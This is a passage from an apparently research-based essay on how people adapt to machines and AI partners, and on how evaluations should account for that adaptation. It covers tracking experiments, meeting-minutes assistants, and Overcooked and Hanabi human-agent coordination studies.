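Later measurements support the basic pattern. In *Using the Hess Adaptive Pilot Model for Modeling Human Operator's Control Adaptations*, Jakimovska, Pool and colleagues (2023) fitted a model to data from ten people who had tracked a target with two simulated machines, one close to speed control and the other close to acceleration control, which is harder. The seven people whose data were good enough to fit for both machines all had smaller estimated phase margins with the harder machine (36° to 63°) than with the easier one (65° to 81°). Some of the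 fits were loose, and the model assumed the same 0.2-second delay for everyone, so the individual numbers are rough.

These people kept more reserve than the most accurate tracking would have left them. In Jakimovska and colleagues' simulations, the most accurate settings gave an average error of 0.013 radians and a phase margin of 44° with the easier machine, and 0.016 radians and 5° with the harder one. The participants corrected errors less forcefully than those settings would have, accepting larger errors in return for more stability and probably less effort. A test that rewarded them only for accuracy might have pushed them closer to instability.

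McRuer and Krendel write that compensating for the machine causes the pilot stress, takes concentration and leaves less capacity to cope with the unexpected. One way to measure this effort directly is to have pilots rate how much they have to compensate. Relying on scores alone is risky because pilots most need that capacity in situations that an ordinary test leaves out.

### When the machine suddenly changes

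If people fit their behavior to a machine, they should do badly for a while when it changes. Weir and Phatak (1967), in *Model of Human Operator Response to Step Transitions in Controlled Element Dynamics*, analyzed recordings of people whose machine changed without warning in the middle of a tracking task. One change made the stick four times weaker. Another reversed its direction and switched it from controlling position to controlling acceleration. The experimenters timed each change so that the error on the screen didn't jump, so people could discover the change only from how the machine responded.

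At first, people kept controlling the machine as if it had not changed, and the error grew. They then made large corrections, often pushing the stick as far as it would go, before settling into a way of controlling the new machine. In the recordings of the simpler changes, this took about three seconds. Weir and Phatak also cite experiments in which people adjusted within two or three seconds to changes they were not consciously aware of, which supports Cowley and Skan's suspicion that pilots could adapt without meaning to.

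The three-second figure does not apply in every case, though. When the new machine tended to drift away from the target on its own, people lost control in about half the runs, and the analysis of these changes excluded those runs. In some data from an earlier study of pilots in a moving cockpit, the error stayed slightly higher for 20 to 30 seconds after the change.

In two of the recordings, people reversed the stick when they didn't need to, and then had to correct themselves. Weir and Phatak suspected that they did this because the stick's direction did reverse in other trials in the same session, and failing to respond to a real reversal had serious consequences. If so, the participants had adapted to the experiment as well as to the machine. Testers who try a series of faulty AI assistants could similarly start to look for faults that an ordinary user wouldn't expect.

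People take longer to report a change than these recordings might suggest. In *Online Identification and Detection of Manual Control Adaptation with Recursive Time Series* (Plaetinck, Pool and colleagues, 2025), eight people pressed a button when they felt that the machine had changed. The machine went from roughly speed control to roughly acceleration control, either almost at once or over about 15 seconds. When people noticed a sudden change, they pressed a median of 5.2 seconds after it. For gradual changes, the median was 11.4 seconds after the midpoint, and most people pressed only when the change was almost complete.

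Participants missed 12 of the 143 changes that Plaetinck and colleagues analyzed. They also pressed the button in 15 of the 47 runs in which nothing changed, although six of those presses came from one person who hadn't realized that not pressing was an option. Twelve of the 15 came in runs with the harder machine, perhaps because people mistook its difficulty for a change.

Plaetinck and colleagues also tried to detect the adjustment from the error and the stick movements alone. When the change was gradual, one of their two methods typically detected it about 4.4 seconds before people pressed the button. But that method was right in fewer than half of the runs, while people were right in 88% of the runs with a change. So records of behavior can show an adjustment before people report it, but these methods were not yet reliable enough to replace asking them.

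Some changes may be too small for people to report. In *Objective evaluation of human manual control adaptation boundaries using a cybernetic approach*, Lu (2018) simulated pilots controlling 505 variants of an aircraft's response. For changes that earlier research had classed as unnoticeable, the amount the simulated pilots moved the controls changed more than their tracking performance did. When Lu asked real people whether they had noticed a change, their answers were inaccurate and inconsistent.

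Improvements are especially easy to miss. In Jakimovska and colleagues' data, when the harder machine was switched for the easier one, the old way of controlling it still worked well enough that tracking didn't visibly get worse. In the model they were testing, people start to adapt when they see unusually large errors, and this switch did not trigger adaptation in the model for any participant. An office manager could likewise keep cutting long recordings in two after a software update had made this unnecessary, because the minutes would still be accurate and she would see no reason to stop.

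### How far this applies to AI assistants

The crossover model describes trained people who give their full attention to one continuous task, use a machine that behaves consistently, and can see the error at every moment. Even flying an aircraft often departs from these conditions, because the pilot has to control several things at once, and working with a language model departs from them further.

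The office manager sends a recording, waits, and reads what comes back. She has no instrument that shows how far the minutes are from what was said in the meeting, so she has to look for mistakes and may not find them. The assistant may give different answers to the same request, and she can change what she wants halfway through, for example by deciding that a list of decisions is enough. For these reasons, nobody can calculate a phase margin for this task.

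People are also under less pressure to adapt to an AI assistant. A pilot who uses the wrong kind of control sees the error grow within seconds, but a person who accepts a bad summary may not find out for months. So there is less reason to expect people to even out the differences between AI assistants as thoroughly as pilots do with simple machines. In Riedl and Weidmann's study, people narrowed the gap between the two language models but didn't close it.

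Cowley and Skan's warning still applies, however, because people may not behave the same way with another AI. This is a problem for simulated users (programs that stand in for people in an evaluation) built from conversations with an older model. They may keep making corrections that a new model doesn't need, or fail to make ones that it does.

The point about reserve also applies here, though less exactly. Suppose the manager can get equally accurate minutes with two assistants, but spends five minutes checking each meeting with one and 20 minutes with the other. In a week with six meetings, the checks take half an hour or two hours, and she can manage either. In a week with 20 meetings, they take an hour and 40 minutes or nearly seven hours. With the second assistant she would probably have to skip some checks, and her director might then see mistakes the assistant had been making all along.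 An evaluator could find this out sooner by timing her checks, or by giving her a busy week's recordings with each assistant.

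## Deciding what an evaluation should judge

The office manager now gets accurate minutes from her AI assistant. The temp who covers for her does not, and nobody has checked whether the manager could still take good minutes by hand. Which of these an evaluator should judge depends on the decision to be made. The manager's results matter for deciding whether to buy a tool for trained staff, the temp's for deciding whether to release a product to the public, and the manager's unaided skill for deciding whether long-term use is good for people.

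### Buying for trained staff

A company that buys an assistant for daily use needs to know what its staff will achieve once they have learned the assistant's habits. The evaluator should give a group of staff about as much training as the company would, then compare the team's score with the scores of the same people alone and the AI alone. The team's score should include the effect of accommodation, because the company will benefit from it. The evaluator should weigh that benefit against the hours of training and any checks the staff have to keep making.

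Most experiments on human-AI pairs measure people who have had little chance to learn to work with the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's finding that pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone. In the typical study, people had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the studies included conditions with such feedback.

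Berger and colleagues compared the performance of human-AI pairs with that of the better partner, in standard deviations. Pairs did worse by 0.17 without feedback and better by 0.12 with it. When the AI explained its answers, pairs did worse by 0.31 without feedback and better by 0.30 with it. Only the 0.31 shortfall was clearly different from zero. Berger and colleagues suspect that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

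None of the studies varied the feedback, so other differences between them may explain the result. Feedback also teaches people about the task, not just about the AI. Offices seldom provide it. For example, nobody tells the manager each evening which decisions her minutes left out. A test without practice probably understates what her company would get from the assistant, but a test that reveals the right answer after every case may overstate it.

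The kind of preparation people get also affects how they use and understand an AI agent. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people worked with an agent on a fast-paced surveillance task. Beforehand, some read documentation about the agent, some practiced with it, and some did neither. Those who practiced worked out much of what the documentation contained and were more willing to experiment with different ways of controlling the agent, but they reported a weaker understanding of its internal processes. Evaluators should therefore give participants the same training that staff will get.

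### Releasing to the public

A developer can't train the public, so it should test an AI with unprepared partners before deciding whether to release it. The basic measure is the first-encounter score, the team score of people who have never worked with the AI. People start adapting during the test, and this accommodation can distort the score. Scoring the first few tasks separately limits the problem. Recruitment can also affect the score, since people who use another chatbot every day bring habits that may happen to suit the new one. The evaluator should also report how many people failed, because an average can hide them.

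Another approach is to use a partner that can't learn a model's habits and make up for them. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, put 19 models into small teams with a scripted teammate that causes a problem. In one kind of task, a colleague who holds a key fact gets upset and withdraws, and the model has to notice and bring the colleague back into the work. The teammate's lines are fixed, but other models choose which line comes next by judging each message from the tested model.

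Wu and colleagues counted only tasks that a model could solve alone when given all the facts. Scores were still 20 to 47 points lower than for teams in which nothing went wrong. The leading models passed only 45% of the tests with upset or withdrawn teammates. These results show weaknesses that a helpful human partner might have hidden. But the benchmark includes no people, so it can't predict how well a member of the public would cope.

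### Judging effects over months

An employer or regulator who wants to know how an AI affects its users has to measure the users. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose treating the model as an intervention and measuring its effects on people with behavioral science methods. Controlled trials can isolate causes, but participants drop out, and those who know researchers are logging their conversations may behave differently.

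Here accommodation is one of the outcomes, and it is easy to confuse with improvements in the AI or in the person's skill at the task. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) recommends periodic checks, such as short tasks without the AI or sessions with a fixed model, to separate changes in the person from changes in the AI and in their joint performance.

An evaluation also needs a comparison group. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied personalized language models over several sessions and found that participants came to feel closer to the model and told it more about themselves. Several of the effects it observed grew by similar amounts in every experimental group. A before-and-after study of only one version might have attributed these shared changes to that version.

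Comparing two groups can still leave the cause unclear. In Nixon and colleagues' study, student teams whose agent drew in quiet members rated it less helpful throughout than the other teams rated theirs. Yet their ratings of their own collaboration started below those of the other teams and finished above them, so a test in the first week would have ranked the agents in the opposite order from a test at the end. Drawing in quiet members may not have caused this improvement. Teams that found their agent less helpful improved more (a correlation of 0.64), as one might expect if students had come together to cope with it. With only 17 teams, Nixon and colleagues could not separate this explanation from the effect of the agent's role.

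### Why accommodation may be no defect

A violin sounds dreadful when a beginner plays it, but nobody blames the violin, because people learn to play and audiences hear trained players. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who penalizes an AI because its users need practice is judging a situation that will soon pass.

Researchers often try to build AI that adapts to people. For example, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022) explore AI that adapts to individuals within a group in *The Role of Adaptation in Collective Human–AI Teaming*. In *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, Flathmann and McNeese point out that people are good at adapting too. In their experiment, which had 60 participants and combined quantitative and qualitative methods, people actively adapted to their AI teammates even when those teammates changed. Flathmann and McNeese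 conclude that human adaptation is a natural and critical part of designing AI teammates.

The experiment supports the claim that people will adapt, but it doesn't show how much a designer should ask them to adapt. The design can also affect how much people improve. In another experiment, reported in *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence*, people improved when the AI gave up control of the team's shared resources over time, but their performance tended to stop improving when the AI took more and more control.

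Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* that testing AI alone steers developers toward replacing people, so they propose *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and an AI solve a task together. The evaluator has to state who takes part, what training they may have, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how the scoring works.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, *AI should not be an imitation game*, summarizes a model's results as Y = f(K, L), where Y is the pair's performance, K is the computing budget, and L is the minutes of human time. Setting L to zero gives the AI's performance alone, and setting K to zero gives the person's. The evaluator can also estimate how much one more minute of human time adds. This would distinguish the two assistants in the previous section, which were equally accurate but needed different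 amounts of checking. The formula has no term for time spent learning the tool beforehand, so the evaluator has to report that separately.

Tests of AI alone can't replace such evaluations. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested models both on doing work tasks themselves and on writing guidance for a weaker model that did them. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the work best was not the best assistant, and on three tasks the weaker model did best with no guidance. A person might have ignored bad guidance more readily than the weaker model did, so these results are better evidence about the advice than about human-AI pairs.

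Testing AI with people costs more than testing it alone, though perhaps less than developers fear. An online proposal, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, estimates that it would cost about $10,000 to test a new model with engineers, using tasks from a regularly updated set of around 50. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) suggests using tests of AI alone for basic screening, stand-ins for people during development, and real participants mainly for systems close to release. It also warns that participants' skill at working with AI can confound the results. A model may look better only because its testers had more practice with AI.

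### What the violin comparison leaves out

Violinists choose their instrument knowing that it will take years to learn, but many people have an AI system because an employer or a software update gave it to them. If 10,000 users each spend an hour learning to get around a fault that the developer could have fixed in 500 hours, the users lose 20 times as much time as the developer saves. That hour is often a good investment for someone who uses the tool every day, but not for someone who needs it only twice.

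Some people can't adjust, or can do so only with great effort. The voice assistant that handled atypical speech poorly required the most adjustment from a user who was least able to change how he or she spoke. A company can train its staff or choose who uses the tool, but a developer releasing a product to the public can do neither, so the argument that people will adapt is much weaker for public products.

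Adjustments can also fail when people need them most. The anesthesiologists had the least time to work around their monitor when a patient was in trouble. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also describes how people who oversee automation can lose track of the situation because they are less engaged or because the automation gives them poor information. Someone who has adapted by paying less attention may therefore be unprepared to step in. Pilots and physicians can partly address these problems by rehearsing emergencies, but only if somebody knows which habits an emergency will disrupt.

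Finally, when people successfully work around a system's faults, developers may not learn of them, as happened with the heart monitor. Those who see adaptation as a resource can reply that workarounds also show developers what to fix. But that requires someone to collect the workarounds and report them to developers, and a team score alone won't prompt anyone to do so.

The violin argument shows that evaluators shouldn't deduct points for every accommodation. But the argument is strongest for people who chose the tool, use it often and have time to learn it, so an evaluator should check whether that describes the people in question.

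### When to count it against the system

Five criteria can help with that judgment. The first is how much time and effort people spend, both in learning to use the AI and each time they use it. Suppose one assistant for writing meeting minutes takes an hour to learn, and another takes six hours but saves five more minutes per meeting. The manager, with six meetings a week, would recover the extra five hours after 60 meetings, or ten weeks, but a temp who stays for two weeks never would. If the second assistant also needs five more minutes of checking per meeting, nobody recovers the extra hours.

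The second criterion is who an adjustment burdens. It counts more heavily if it falls on someone who gets no benefit from the system, such as a colleague who has to correct the minutes afterward.

The third is whether people know they are adjusting. *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (2024) found that teams picked up an AI's vocabulary even when they recognized that the AI was unhelpful and did not trust it. The process appeared to be automatic. In *AI's Social Forcefield*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) argue that such alignment extends to how teams think and coordinate. People who don't notice an adjustment can't report it to the developer or explain it to a replacement.

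The fourth is what happens if the adjustment fails, for example because the person is tired or the AI has changed. The fifth is whether people can undo the adjustment, which depends on whether they still have the old equipment and the skills to use it.

Two cases from earlier sections show how the criteria work. In one, a developer adds a line to an instruction file telling a coding agent to run the tests before reporting success. In the other, anesthesiologists estimate the true blood pressure from numbers that change too slowly.

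| Criterion | Instruction to run the tests | Estimating blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A minute or so, once | Attention at every rapid change, often at the busiest times |
| Who bears it | The developer, who also benefits | The anesthesiologist, and the patient if the estimate is wrong |
| Whether people know | Yes, the line is in writing | The anesthesiologists did, but the designers could easily miss it |
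| If it fails | Little harm if another check runs the tests anyway | The surgeon may act on a wrong pressure |
| Whether people can undo it | Yes, by deleting the line | Only by opening a better display, which took many steps |

A company choosing a coding agent for experienced developers could almost ignore the first case. The second should count heavily against the monitor, even if every senior anesthesiologist estimates well. An evaluation shouldn't just add the criteria into a total, because a habit that takes little effort, is well known and can be reversed is still a serious problem if one lapse could injure someone.

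The verdict on the coding agent also depends on the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. If the developer wants to release the agent to people who have never programmed, many of them won't know to ask for tests or be able to tell that the agent didn't run them. The missing line would then count against the agent much more.

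## Running studies of how well an AI cooperates

To find out how well an AI cooperates, an evaluator has to give it partners and watch what happens. Researchers have mostly done this with games, where the score is clear and they can change one partner while keeping everything else the same. They have relied heavily on Overcooked and Hanabi.

In Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and try to deliver as many dishes as possible before time runs out. In the simplest version they make onion soup, so someone has to carry onions to a pot, fetch a plate, fill it when the soup is ready and take it to the counter. In the research version the players can't talk, and they easily block each other because the kitchens are so small. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that have used the game to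 study cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

In an experiment, MIT Lincoln Laboratory used Hanabi, a card game it compares to solitaire for several players. The players try to stack the cards of each suit in order, but each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the rules strictly limit the hints they may give. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal meaning. One pair might treat a hint about a card as a request to play it, and another as a warning to keep it. Either convention works if both partners share it, but a team that mixes them will waste good cards.

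### Why agents trained with copies of themselves fail with people

The simplest way to train an agent for such a game is self-play, which pairs it with copies of itself. This has worked very well for competitive games such as Go, but in cooperative games the copies develop habits that strangers don't share. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of an agent at the stove whose partner always brought onions from the right during training. If a person brings them from the left, the agent may not react properly, because it has never seen this.

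AI agents can also fail to cooperate with agents they didn't train with. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) used a version of Overcooked in which the partners have to settle on one of three recipes without talking. Agents succeeded in every game with their training partners, but in only 18.75% of games with agents from other training runs. Some pairs failed even when both agents had learned to make the same recipe, so they must have differed in other habits too.

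A self-play agent can do badly with people even when it follows a common convention. Sarkar and colleagues had 25 people play with several agents and classified how they played with the best one. Twenty of them mostly followed the same convention as the self-play agent. The self-play agent had the lowest average score with people, 2.08, compared with 3.68 for the best agent, which had trained on several conventions. Nobody stuck to one convention throughout, and the self-play agent probably couldn't handle the exceptions. Some of the 20 may also have been adapting to the best agent.

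In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced the Overcooked test and found that self-play agents did much worse with people than with their own copies. To address this, they trained other agents alongside a program that imitated human players. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent without human data by partnering it with a varied group of self-play agents, including half-trained versions that stood in for less skilled partners.

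Also in 2021, Lincoln Laboratory tested whether an agent that cooperated well with unfamiliar agents would do so with people. Twenty-nine people played Hanabi with a learned agent and with a bot that followed hand-written rules, without knowing which was which. The learned agent had previously achieved the highest score on record for two agents that had never met. With people, its scores were not statistically different from the bot's, so the scores alone gave no reason to choose one over the other. But all 29 participants preferred the bot. They found the learned agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, and self-described experts gave up on it more often than others did.

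### Twenty games with the same agent

In the Hanabi study, the score hid how people felt about their partner. A score can also hide changes in what people do. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) introduces software for building such games and running them online, and demonstrates it with an Overcooked experiment. The researchers recruited 29 people to play 20 games each with the same agent in a kitchen called Cramped Room. The agent had trained in self-play and did not learn further during the study. Another 40 people played 20 games in human pairs. After the researchers excluded participants who had been almost completely inactive or had left the page, 23 people who played with the agent and 18 human pairs remained.

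Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per game. Teams of one person and the agent delivered substantially fewer, and their score didn't change significantly over the 20 games, while the human pairs improved steadily. But the people playing with the agent took over a growing share of their team's deliveries, and they seemed to prefer finishing dishes to putting onions in the pot. An evaluator who looked only at the team score might have concluded that people learned nothing from playing with the agent.

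McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people probably did keep learning, but that this didn't show in the score because the agent could do most of the work alone. Two people had to develop a shared strategy from nothing, so their learning did show. This is plausible, but a person who was learning to help the agent should still have raised the score, because there was room for improvement: a person and the agent delivered far fewer dishes than two copies of the agent. People may have learned to deliver dishes without becoming more useful, or they may have got better at one step while getting in the agent's way at another.

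Counting deliveries can't settle this, because delivery is only the last step, and someone who delivers every soup may still do little of the work. Counts of onions, plates and collisions would give a better picture. The payment may also have affected how people played. Participants earned three cents per dish up to a limit of $1.50, or 50 dishes, so a team that averaged five dishes per game would reach the limit after 10 games and earn nothing more for the other 10. And if some participants thought that only their own deliveries counted, they had a reason to make the deliveries themselves.

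The experiment also had only 23 people, so a modest improvement could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. People signed up separately for the two parts of the study, so those who played with the agent may have differed from those who played with another person. McDonald and Gonzalez call the experiment a proof of concept rather than a definitive psychological study. It supports the recommendation that evaluators record who does what more strongly than it supports any general claim about how people adapt.

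### Practice, order and partners

Several recent studies have tested new cooking agents on people. They include the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Biswas and colleagues, *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026), and *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025). The studies differ widely in how long people spent with each agent.

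| Study | People | Agents per person | Time with each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 6 | One game |
| *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies* | 119 | 3 | One four-minute round |
| Wang and colleagues | 36 | 4 | Eight rounds in a row |
| Biswas and colleagues | 25 | 2 | Two rounds of five games |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 24 | 2 | One session of about 20 minutes |
| McDonald and Gonzalez | 23 | 1 | 20 games in a row |

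A single game with each agent only approximates a first-encounter score, because by the time people meet the sixth agent, they have practised the game with five others and may have picked up habits from them. Zhang and colleagues put the agents in a random order for each person, so no agent had the advantage of always coming last. But only the first agent each person met gives a clean first-encounter score. With 73 people divided between two kitchens, and six agents to start with, only about six people started with each agent in each kitchen, which is too few for a reliable comparison. The problem grows with the number of games. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), each participant played 35 games, one with each of seven agents in each of five kitchens.

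Short tests also can't show how people adapt, and they are common. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and classed 23 as single-shot designs in which nobody adapts. Only 11 observed more than one episode of interaction, and only seven involved people and AI adapting to each other. These numbers aren't rates for the whole field, because the review chose works to cover a range of methods and included some that only built sensors or benchmarks. Still, the review looked specifically for work on adaptive collaboration and found little that could show adaptation over time.

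Evaluators also have to decide whom people practise with. Biswas and colleagues gave participants one practice game and 10 trial games with simple rule-based agents before the real test. This teaches people the controls, but they may also adapt to the practice partners. Practising alone, or with several partners who behave differently, makes that less likely. Results can also depend on the kitchen. When Zhang and colleagues paired agents with each other in 100 new kitchens, those that had trained in only one kitchen failed. Testing an agent in the kitchen where it trained could therefore make it look more cooperative than it would be in other kitchens.

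An agent that acts much faster than a person can also raise the team score without cooperating. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies* prevented this by letting its agents act only as often as an average human player.

Human pairs are a useful baseline because they show how much improvement the game allows, but the baseline depends on which pairs are used. The people in McDonald and Gonzalez's study were learning together, while Sarkar and colleagues used an expert human partner, with whom people averaged 3.25. Their best agent beat this, but it might not have beaten two people who had practised together for a week. Both people in a human pair also learn, so they would probably improve more than a person with a fixed agent, even an excellent one.

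### Who contributed, and who liked it

To understand a team score, evaluators can report the person's and the agent's scores separately and ask people which agent they preferred. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, did both with a game in which a person and an agent catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. Some of their agents followed rules meant to make them considerate, such as not interfering when the person was already chasing a target. Another, which they called Ignorant, took no account of the person and tried to score as many points as it could.

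When there were few targets, teams with the Ignorant agent scored highest. But people's own scores were lowest with this agent, and they chose it in only 20% of its comparisons with other agents. One of the considerate agents had almost the same team score, and people chose it 65% of the time. When there were many targets, people got in the agents' way less, but they still chose the Ignorant agent only 23% of the time.

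People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, and when targets were scarce they avoided agents that took targets they were already chasing. Neither the person's score nor the agent's predicted which agent people chose. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want to contribute meaningfully. This might also explain why people in McDonald and Gonzalez's study took over the deliveries even though the score didn't improve, since delivering a dish is the most visible contribution a player can make.

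People who rate an agent can say whether it was frustrating, but they may be wrong about what it did. This matters most when the agent is adapting too, because then both sides are changing at once.

### When both sides adapt

In 2016, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues studied how people and robots adapt to each other. In their main example, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. They can turn it either way around, but one way works better because the robot can see the door. The person may not know this and start turning it the other way. The robot estimates how willing the person is to change. If the person seems adaptable, the robot keeps trying to turn the table the better way. If the person keeps insisting, the robot gives in so as not to lose their trust. Teams in the experiments were more effective when the robot adapted like this. People rated the robot's performance and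 their trust in it about as highly as after an established form of training in which the person and robot swap roles.

The robot does well partly by getting people to adapt to it. Their new way of working is better for the shared task, so this isn't a fault, but an evaluator who reported only the team's success would miss that the people had changed.

The NestRL agent learned something similar without anyone programming it in. Biswas and colleagues started with simple agents that each stuck to one recipe. They then trained a second group of agents with these, which learned to wait until the partner's choice was clear and then follow it. Finally, they stopped the followers from learning and trained the NestRL agent with them. In simulations with new followers, the NestRL agent committed to a recipe before its partner in about 80% of games, and the partner took up that recipe in 84% of those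 games.

In the study with 25 people, teams with the NestRL agent delivered the dish in 79.6% of games, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE, an earlier method also designed to adapt to its partner. The success rate rose over the five games of a round with NestRL and stayed flat with PACE. Biswas and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent's adaptation. The lack of improvement with PACE suggests that general practice at the game doesn't explain it. But people may also have found it easier to adjust to an agent that took the lead. An evaluator could separate these explanations by giving some participants a version of the agent whose memory is reset after each game, since any remaining rise would come from the people.

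Participants also rated NestRL as more adaptive than PACE, 4.42 compared with 2.56 on a seven-point scale. If NestRL led participants as often as it led its simulated partners, the participants were doing much of the adapting and crediting it to NestRL. Recording who committed to a recipe first in each game would show whether this happened.

Participants' beliefs about their partners could also have affected the results. They were told that each of the four main rounds would have a different AI partner, but they actually met each agent in two rounds. They therefore had little reason to use what they had learned about an agent when they met it again. Researchers who want to measure accommodation should tell participants when they are playing with the same partner again.

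### Swapping partners

Keeping the agent fixed makes it easier to attribute changes to people, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from skill at the game and how much from accommodating that agent. A partner swap, where people practise with one agent and then play with another, helps to tell the two apart.

In a hypothetical study, an evaluator randomly assigns people to agent A or agent B, scores their first few games, lets them practise with that agent, and scores them again. Those who practised with A then play with B.

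| Group (invented scores) | Team score |
|---|---|
| New users with A | 50 |
| New users with B | 70 |
| After practice with A | 80 |
| After practice with B | 82 |
| Practised with A, then moved to B | 55 |

New users scored 20 points higher with B than with A, so B is the better partner for anyone who has no time to practise, even though the final scores were almost equal (80 with A and 82 with B). People improved by 30 points with A and only 12 with B, but this doesn't necessarily mean that A is better at teaching people the game.

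The swap suggests that practice with A did not mainly teach people the game. If it had, they should have scored at least 70 with B, as people with no practice did. Instead they scored 55, because they had learned habits that suited A and caused trouble with B. A company whose staff already used A would make an expensive mistake if it treated the two agents as interchangeable based on their final scores.

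The swap doesn't reveal how much people learned about the game itself. Let g be the points they gained in general skill and h the points they lost because of habits from A. Then

70 + g − h = 55, so h = g + 15.

If the people who moved from A to B gained no general skill from their earlier practice, their habits lowered their scores by 15 points, but if general skill added 10 points, the habits took away 25. Watching a few more games would help distinguish these cases. If these people reached 82 with B much sooner than new users did, their earlier practice probably taught them something useful.

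Two more groups would make the test stronger. One group should practise with B and then switch to A, because the habits may cause trouble in only one direction. The other should be told they are getting a new partner but keep the old one, since people may play worse after any announced change.

A swap can also need fewer participants than a comparison of final scores. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

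2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ (difference)²

people. Detecting the 15-point gap between swapped and new users of B takes about 28 people per group, but detecting the two-point gap in final scores takes almost 1,570.

Studies in which each person plays with several agents already contain some swaps, because people come to each agent after playing with different partners. An evaluator could reanalyze the results by grouping people according to their previous partner. But in Wang and colleagues' study, for example, only about nine people would have moved directly from any given agent to any other, so this analysis would detect only a large effect.

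Researchers have tested agents by switching their partners. Wang and colleagues switched their CooT agent from one simulated partner to another with different preferences, and it took between one and six games to recover. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes switching simulated partners mid-game. The same procedure would work with people if researchers switched the agent instead and recorded how long each person took to recover.

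### Programs that stand in for people

Recruiting people is expensive, so researchers often use simulated users instead. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes this as a growing practice and cites a 2025 Hanabi benchmark whose test partners imitate human players.

An imitation model learns from recordings to predict what a person would do in each situation. It can be based on very little data. For each of five kitchens, Zhang and colleagues built their test model from five recorded games, or only three in one case. It was a small network without memory, so it could react to where its partner was standing but couldn't learn the partner's habits during a game. The recordings came from Carroll and colleagues' games between people, so no player was adjusting to an AI.

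Researchers can also train a large group of agents, keep some of them out of the tested agent's training, and use those as unfamiliar partners in the test. This makes it easy to produce partners with many different styles and skill levels. But agents trained by the same method may share habits that no person has.

For tasks that involve conversation, a language model can play the user. An evaluator might tell a model to act as an office manager and ask for minutes of a meeting. The model can pursue a goal and respond to almost anything the assistant writes. But it might be much more patient than a real manager, or supply missing details in a form that happens to suit another language model.

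Ahmad and colleagues tested two agents, HiPT (an earlier method) and IAD (their own), with both an imitation model and 24 people. The table shows average rewards, rounded to whole numbers.

| Kitchen | HiPT, imitation model | HiPT, people | IAD, imitation model | IAD, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 | 80 | 149 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 | 136 | 124 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 78 | 46 | 97 | 60 |
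| Counter Circuit | 35 | 40 | 44 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 | 20 | 35 | 35 |

The imitation model ranked the agents correctly in every kitchen, but it predicted their rewards with people poorly. In Asymmetric Advantages, where the players can work mostly on their own, HiPT's reward was twice as high with people as with the imitation model. In Coordination Ring, where players easily get in each other's way, the reward was much lower with people than with the model. The games with people may have been a different length from the games with the model, which would change the rewards. But a difference in length alone should have made the rewards with people higher in every kitchen or lower in every kitchen, not higher in one and lower in another.

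Rankings are less reliable when agents perform similarly. Wang and colleagues tested four agents in Coordination Ring with 10 simulated partners that had various hidden preferences, and then with 36 people.

| Agent | Average reward, simulated partners | Average reward, people |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Behavior cloning | 26.2 | 51.0 |

HSP ranked narrowly first with the simulated partners and last with people. This reversal isn't very surprising, because the differences among the top three in simulation were within the margin of error. HSP may also have had an advantage in simulation, because the same method produced its training partners and the test partners. The result for behavior cloning, an agent that imitates recorded play, is harder to dismiss, because it was clearly the worst with simulated partners but did about as well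 as MEP with people.

### Do simulated users adapt too little?

One explanation for that result is that people made up for the agent's weaknesses. They played eight rounds in a row with it and could learn what it did badly, while the simulated partners kept the same preferences throughout and had learned nothing about it. If that explanation is right, simulated partners that adapt too little will make a poor agent look worse than it would be for practised users.

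Fixed partners can also make an agent look better than it is. Biswas and colleagues report that earlier methods succeeded in about 95% of games with partners that never changed their recipe, but in only 35% to 56% of games with partners that tried to follow the agent. The agents had learned to wait and see what their partner was making, so when the partner waited too, nobody started cooking.

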